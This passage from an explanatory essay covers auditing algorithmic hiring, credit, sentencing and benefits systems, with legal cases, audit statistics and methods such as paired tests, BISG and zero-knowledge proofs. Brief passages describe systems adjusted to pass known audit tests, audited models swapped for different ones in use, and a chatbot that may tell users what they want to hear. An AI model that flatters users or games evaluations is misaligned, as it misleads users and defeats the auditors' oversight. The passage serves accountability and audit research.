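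| The threshold | Employer or vendor | Which scores lead to a rejection? |
| Decision logs | Employer or vendor, if anyone kept them | Which version of the system scored this person, and did anyone overrule it? |
| Results by group | Often nobody | Do selection rates or errors differ between groups? |

One missing item can make the others much less useful. Suppose a vendor releases the scores of 100 people in each of two groups but not the selection threshold. In group A, 50 people score 0.85, 40 score 0.75 and 10 score 0.60. In group B, the numbers are 30, 60 and 10. With a threshold of 0.70, the system selects 90% of both groups. With a threshold of 0.80, it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. An auditor who has only the scores can't tell whether the system selected both groups at the same rate.

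The definition of the outcome is probably the easiest item to disclose, and it can reveal the most, as it did for the hospital software that predicted cost.

### Secret, unreadable or never recorded

A vendor may withhold the weights in its formula from an auditor as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The weights still exist, so a court or regulator can order the vendor to hand the formula over.

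An order to disclose a model does less good if nobody can interpret it. Gichoya and colleagues had full access to the networks they had trained to recognise race in X-rays, but still could not find what the networks relied on. Publishing their millions of weights would not have helped anyone else find it either.

Other records were never kept, so a court can't order anyone to produce them. Suppose an employer keeps files only on the people it interviewed, 60 men and 40 women. If 120 men and 80 women applied, it interviewed half of each group. If 120 men and 160 women applied, it interviewed half of the men and a quarter of the women. An auditor who has only those files can't tell which happened.

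Trade secrets and opaque training can both obstruct an audit when an employer buys a résumé screener built on a general-purpose language model. A woman who applies in March and is rejected might complain in September. The employer would have her résumé and a recommendation to reject her. The vendor would have the prompt, the written instructions it gave the model, but would consider it a trade secret. The model's developer would have the weights and the training data, and would share neither with the vendor. Even with the weights, nobody could tell just by inspecting them how the model treats the name of her college.

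If the vendor switched to a newer model in June and kept no record of the old version, a test in September can't show how the March system would have treated her. The test might even show the opposite bias, since Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap reversed between older and newer generations of models.

### Secret scores in two American courts

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's sentence that relied partly on COMPAS. He had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the risk assessment when refusing probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

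Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed its questions or calculated its scores. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He argued that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, that they described groups instead of him, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it counted sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not settle the point, and held that using sex made the scores more accurate either way.

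Loomis lost 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court did not order Northpointe to disclose anything. It ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders too high, and that it needs constant monitoring. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

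The court thought it important that Loomis could correct his answers. That would let him fix a wrong arrest count, but finding out whether arrests act as a proxy for race would take the score's weights and other defendants' records. The warnings are also hard to use, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased does not learn by how much.

Teachers in Houston had more success in 2017 challenging their school district's use of scoring software. The district used software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district. The teachers argued that they could lose their jobs because of a mistake they had no way to find. Their expert had more access to the code than a teacher would get, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also said that correcting one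 teacher's data would require rerunning the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

A federal judge let only the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The judge did not make SAS disclose its code, reasoning that a public agency should stop using a secret algorithm that denies people a fair process, and that the company could then keep its secret. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

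That remedy seems better than a written warning. It protects the vendor's investment and gives public agencies a reason to buy software that people can check. But it came from one trial court before any trial, and it relied on constitutional rights that apply to public employers, so an applicant to a private company could not use the same argument.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) describes how Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of benefit fraud. The tax authority ran its own detection system, so abolishing trade secrets would not have helped these families. The government had presented the system as an objective replacement for officials' judgement, but it penalised low incomes and dual nationality. Because nationality carries information about ethnic origin, anyone with access to the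 list of inputs could have spotted this proxy.

Parents did not have that access. The model selected claims for closer inspection, but even the officials who inspected them received no reason for the selection. Some parents who asked for their files got largely blacked-out pages. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

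The model was only part of the cause. Officials also demanded that families repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes, which they could have done without software. O'Sullivan adds that flagging poor families at equal rates across racial groups would not make a punitive policy fair.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

European data protection law gives people a right that Loomis did not have, the right to information about automated decisions. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet withheld some of the information as a trade secret, relying on an Austrian rule that excluded access in such cases, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets*.

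The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that member states cannot have a rule like that. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe its procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company that believes the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

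The ruling makes it harder for companies to refuse outright, but *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weighs their data. The right at issue in the ruling also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm may argue that it doesn't apply where an employee approves each result.

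An explanation given to one person also can't reveal a pattern across a group. A borrower in the North postcode of the earlier bank example might learn that the same application from South would have succeeded, which shows that the model uses the postcode. To show that the postcode is a proxy, the borrower would also need to know who lives in each area, and a right of access to one's own data doesn't cover the neighbours' data.

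### Job applicants and the Eightfold score

Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and did not get an interview. PayPal uses software from Eightfold AI. In January 2026, Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* says the software gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for a job, and that employers typically look only at high-scoring applicants. Applicants never see the score or the data behind it.

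The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells background checks, so they do not need to prove discrimination. If so, a 1970 federal law would require employers to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and show it to them before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also dispute errors.

Eightfold replies that it supplies software and does not sell reports. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company denied in a further brief that it compiles files on applicants from outside sources. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants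 Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold also told the press it does "not scrape social media and the like". The complaint says Eightfold's own privacy policy describes taking professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Much of the case may depend on whether Eightfold used such data to score these applicants, who have no way to check.

The case is now in federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mills still treated it as undecided on 1 October in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

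If the applicants win, they may be able to correct a wrong job title, but they still won't know whether the score disadvantages a racial group. The complaint gives one clue, quoting Eightfold's statements that the model learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, including who got interviews, offers or jobs. If so, the model partly predicts employers' past choices, biased or not. A discrimination suit can reveal more, because both sides must exchange evidence if it goes ahead. A judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face more of the claims in *Mobley v. Workday* (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026), so those claims may reach that stage.

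### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Vendors spend heavily on data and development, and a competitor who copied the result would avoid that expense. Eightfold, for instance, advertises that its system draws on over 1.5 billion data points. Protecting that investment is a fair reason to keep training data and weights secret, but a poor reason to withhold the definition of the outcome or each group's selection rates, which would help a competitor little.

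People may also cheat if they know what a system looks for. An applicant who learns that a screener rewards a certain phrase will add it to the résumé, and someone planning benefit fraud would like to know which claims officials never inspect. But nobody can change their age or past convictions to get a better score, and some changes people can make, such as paying bills on time, are welcome. If an input is easy to fake, the organisation should perhaps reconsider using it.

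Privacy is the best reason not to publish training data, which may include records of people's debts and illnesses, but it does not justify withholding the data from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

The law professor Rebecca Wexler made a similar point about criminal trials in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). In disputes between business rivals, courts already use protective orders, which let one side inspect the other's secrets but not pass them on. Rivals could profit from those secrets far more than a defendant could, so Wexler argues that companies should have no special right to withhold trade secrets from the defence in criminal cases. Her proposal would have helped Loomis, but it only helps people who are already in court and can find an expert, and the Houston expert's difficulties show that access to code may not be enough.

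*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, 2020) argues that courts should use simple public models instead of secret ones. One such model, built from the Broward County data, predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it in a few seconds.

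Everyone can also see that the rule uses sex and age, and can argue about whether it should. A readable rule can still be unfair, because the previous offences it uses are a proxy for race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age had unequal error rates much like those of COMPAS. Simple rules are less likely to perform as well as complex models on X-rays or free text.

Secrecy can mislead a system's critics as well. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS and found that its scores did not seem to depend on age in the way Northpointe had described. ProPublica had compared similar Black and White defendants using assumptions about age that did not fit the scores. When Rudin and colleagues accounted for age better, they found no evidence in the data that COMPAS depended on race except through age and criminal history. Northpointe could have settled the question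 years earlier by publishing the formula.

### Whether people are easier to examine

Human decisions don't meet an ideal of openness either, so it would be unfair to hold these systems to one. The judge in *Loomis* said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and nobody could test that. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A program can be run again with only the applicant's race changed, but a manager can't repeat a decision that way and may not know why the applicant seemed unsuitable.

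"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the *trainer*, the program that learns from past data, from the *screener*, the finished model that scores people. If a firm keeps its training data, the list of inputs it considered and the outcome it chose, an investigator can run the trainer again without a suspicious input or with a different outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues varied the outcome when they compared models that predicted cost with models that predicted illness.

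The argument is convincing for a firm that trains its own model, as long as the law requires the firm to keep these records and hand them over. It is weaker for a tool built on a general-purpose model, because no employer or court could realistically repeat the training. An investigator could still test the screener, but only if someone had kept the right version.

### What developers disclose about training data

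Developers of general-purpose models have become less open. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but IBM's result suggests that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

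The EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers are to name large public datasets and list the websites from which they collected the most text. They must also give documentation, including information about the type and origin of the data, to companies that build products on their models. Both duties allow developers to protect trade secrets.

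A list of the websites in a training dataset won't reveal much about proxies. Researchers could work out how little African American English major training datasets contain because they could examine the documents. With only a summary, they could not have counted those texts or seen which ones the developer's filters had removed.

The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, deal more directly with missing records. High-risk systems must automatically log their operation, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Inside Privacy predicts that courts will draw on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling when they interpret that right. But the Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and employers need to keep the logs for only six months. If an applicant complains a year after a rejection, the employer may have lawfully deleted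 the logs.

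## What can outsiders test, and how far can audits be relied on?

Applicants, journalists and regulators can learn something about a system even if its owner discloses very little. Their access determines what they can establish, and it ranges from a page of published percentages to the model and its training data.

### Published rates and paired applications

Some employers publish each group's selection rate. An outsider can use these rates to calculate impact ratios and, with the number of applicants, check whether a gap could be due to chance. But an outsider can't tell from the rates what caused the gap. An impact ratio of 0.70 could come from a proxy, biased hiring records or a real difference in qualifications.

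Outsiders can also create their own evidence by sending pairs of applications that differ in one signal, such as the name. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 pairs to employers. In 60 pairs, only the applicant with the White-sounding name gets a reply, and in 30, only the one with the Black-sounding name does. The other 910 pairs show no difference. If names had no effect, the 90 unequal pairs should split about evenly, so

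z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) = 3.2,

which is well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Nothing else differed between the applications, so this is strong evidence that the names caused the gap.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest US test of this kind, using invented applicants. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to Bommasani and colleagues. But the researchers saw only whether an employer replied, so they couldn't tell whether a program or a person had turned an applicant down. Some screening, such as pymetrics' games, is hard to test with invented applicants. Testing for discrimination by postcode or dialect would also require separate pairs of applicants, because a test of names doesn't measure it.

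### Querying the system directly

With black-box access, a tester can submit inputs to the program and see its outputs without going through an employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access. Black-box tests provide evidence about the specific system being audited, and they work on any kind of model. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of résumés that differ only in the name can prove that a name can change its decision. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to repeat each query.

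A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose a tester tries n random pairs and the decision never changes. With 95% confidence, the true share of pairs in which it would change is below the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n.

After 3,000 pairs, the limit is 0.1%, which could still mean 4,000 changed decisions in a system that screens 4 million applications. The limit applies only to résumés like the ones in the test.

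*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes further weaknesses. A developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. The tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. For example, if a vendor's software deletes names before the model reads a résumé, swapping names will have no effect. The model may still favour one group's names, and that bias would appear if a client switched the deletion off.

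### Decision logs

Logs show what happened to real applicants. The pymetrics logs identified the same person across employers, so Bommasani and colleagues could find people whom the software had rejected everywhere they applied. No single employer could have seen this in its own files.

But logs contain only what somebody chose to record. The pymetrics logs held each applicant's score but not what the employer did with it. Some clients saw two categories and others saw three or five, so even a complete list of scores doesn't show each employer's cutoff.

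### The model and its training data

Casper and colleagues distinguish two deeper kinds of access. *White-box access* covers the model's weights and internal values, and *outside-the-box access* covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with a chatbot that may be telling users what they want to hear. By reading its answers, an auditor can find examples of this but can't rule it out. If no program can predict whether a user is conservative or liberal from the chatbot's internal numerical values, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for race inside a hiring model in the same way. Finding it would prove less, because a model can encode race without using it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

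Outside-the-box access is probably more useful for finding proxies, because it can reveal biased records or a badly chosen outcome. But neither kind of access replaces logs. An auditor who has only the model doesn't know who applied, so can't calculate a selection rate.

Developers worry that wider access will leak their secrets. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and suggest ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the model, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, in a secure room. They could also sign confidentiality agreements like those used in financial audits. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditor had, since a clean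 result from a few queries means much less than one from a full inspection.

### Estimating race from surname and address

In paired tests, the researcher chooses which group each application suggests, but an auditor who compares real people needs to know their groups and often lacks this information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy law and people's reluctance to answer questions about their group among the reasons. It adds that US lenders have to ensure fairness without collecting data on applicants' race or sex.

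A common solution in the US is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG, which estimates race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone with that surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for where the person lives:

P(race r | surname, place) = P(r | surname) × P(place | r) / Σ P(r′ | surname) × P(place | r′),

where the sum covers every racial group r′. P(place | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in that neighbourhood.

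Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. The neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 10,000 White people. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67.

The formula assumes that surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group. That is wrong where, for example, many people with the same surname have settled in one area.

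The auditor can then count this person as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one, or assign the person to the likelier group. Both methods can distort the gap between groups, as the earlier example of North and South shows. The two areas are the same size, group A makes up 80% of North and 20% of South, and the auditor knows only where each applicant lives. One lender approves everyone in South and nobody in North. A second lender ignores postcodes and approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B in both areas.

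| | True approval rates (A, B) | Estimate using probabilities | Estimate using the likelier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that uses postcode | 20%, 80% | 20%, 80% | 0%, 100% |
| Lender that uses group membership | 50%, 80% | 60%, 70% | 56%, 74% |

The second lender approves 56% of applicants in North and 74% in South. Using probabilities, the auditor estimates group A's approval rate as 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 74%, or about 60%. The true impact ratio is 0.63, but the estimate is 0.85, so a lender that openly favours group B would pass the four-fifths rule.

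The probabilities give the right answer only if the lender approves members of both groups at the same rate once surname and address are held fixed. They are therefore good at detecting the use of postcodes as proxies but bad at detecting discrimination based on something the auditor can't see, such as an applicant's face or accent. In other cases the estimated gap can be too large. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, adds that the accuracy of such estimates often varies between groups. An auditor who can ask a sample of applicants for their race should use the answers to check the estimates.

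### EU limits on testing with sensitive data

European data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, religion, health or certain other traits, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so bias involving them is easier to test for.

Estimating ethnicity doesn't avoid the prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice reads "revealing" broadly, so a surname or postcode can count as sensitive if someone could infer ethnicity from it. Some scholars would apply this reading only when the organisation intends to make the inference, but an auditor who estimates ethnicity does intend to make it. Papageorgiou argues that the estimate is also sensitive data, even when it is wrong.

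Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the exception for testing high-risk systems for bias applies only where processing sensitive data is "strictly necessary". Papageorgiou judges necessity by how intrusive a method is, how well it works and whether it is reasonable compared with the alternatives. A company that could ask volunteers for their ethnicity might therefore struggle to justify guessing everyone's. The exception is written for the companies that provide the systems, and it bars them from giving other parties access to the data. An outside auditor may have to send the provider a test to run and rely on the results the provider sends back.

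### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must pay for an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, but not by age or disability. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool, but they don't have to offer a different procedure to people who object unless another law requires it. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio that tools must meet.

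In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool that counts for less than some other factor is exempt, so two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is exempt, and outsiders can't check that decision. A missing report could therefore mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

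Employers also have a reason not to publish bad audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while publishing bad results could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination claim. The published results may therefore look better than those of hiring tools in general.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios.

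Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 60% of White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.83. Another 50 applicants have no race on record. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 50/150 and the ratio 0.56. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.11. With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. The method makes the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they instead spread these people across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

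Many audits also reveal little about the employer that published them. The law lets a vendor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance seems to group different jobs together, which can hide adverse impact in one of them. Where real data are scarce, auditors may use test data, and some used applicant scores from a random number generator.

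For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's threshold. If half of each of two equal-sized groups score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth might interview 15% of one group and 5% of the other, a ratio of 0.33.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relies on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the responsible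 department.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since become more aggressive in its enforcement generally under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But more inspections won't reveal much about discrimination if employers can still decide that the law doesn't cover them, or publish an audit based on other companies' applicants.

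### Who pays and who controls the findings

Under Local Law 144, the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor with no financial stake in the client may still want to be hired again next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The public can't tell whether that is because clients don't publish failures.

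Researchers have examined pymetrics twice, under different arrangements. In a 2021 audit funded by the company, outside researchers worked with its staff to check how it had trained seven of its models. Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study examined real decisions instead. Because the two studies examined different things, the first one's more favourable result doesn't show that the funding influenced it. But the contrast shows how much an audit's findings depend on who chooses its question.

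The contract for the 2026 study gave pymetrics no veto. The company had 30 days to read a draft and could demand only the removal of confidential information. It could also delay publication by another 30 days to apply for patents, and start fixing problems before negative findings came out.

But either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. They also couldn't share the data, so other researchers can't easily check the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

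### Is the audited model the one in use?

An audited firm can show the auditor a better model than the one it uses on the public, either on purpose or because it updates the model after the audit. Even a fully independent auditor can miss the difference.

Auditors can check whether the model a firm has provided is the one it uses by running past cases through it and comparing the results with the logged decisions. If the two models disagree on 5% of applicants, a random sample of 60 cases has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one disagreement. This check works only if the logs are genuine and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Testers can also submit applications through ordinary accounts, without telling the firm, and compare the answers with those of the provided model.

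Cryptography offers a stronger check that keeps the model secret. It relies on a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but in practice the firm can't find different weights that match it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The firm publishes the commitment.
2. The auditor chooses the test cases and tests the model. Because the firm has already committed to its weights, it can't adjust them to suit the test.
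3. For each later decision, the firm supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed model produced this score from this application without revealing the weights.
4. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof against the published commitment.

A firm that switched models could not produce valid proofs. A firm could also use a zero-knowledge proof in the second step to show that the model passes the test, so even the auditor never sees the weights.

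These proofs take far more computing than the decision itself, and the amount grows with the size of the model, so they are much more practical for a small scoring formula than for a large language model. Every update also needs a new commitment and, ideally, a new audit. The proofs don't show that an employer followed the score, or that the auditor's test cases resembled the people who later applied. If the auditor tested the model on made-up applicants, the firm can prove that it still uses the same model, but not that the model treats real applicants fairly.
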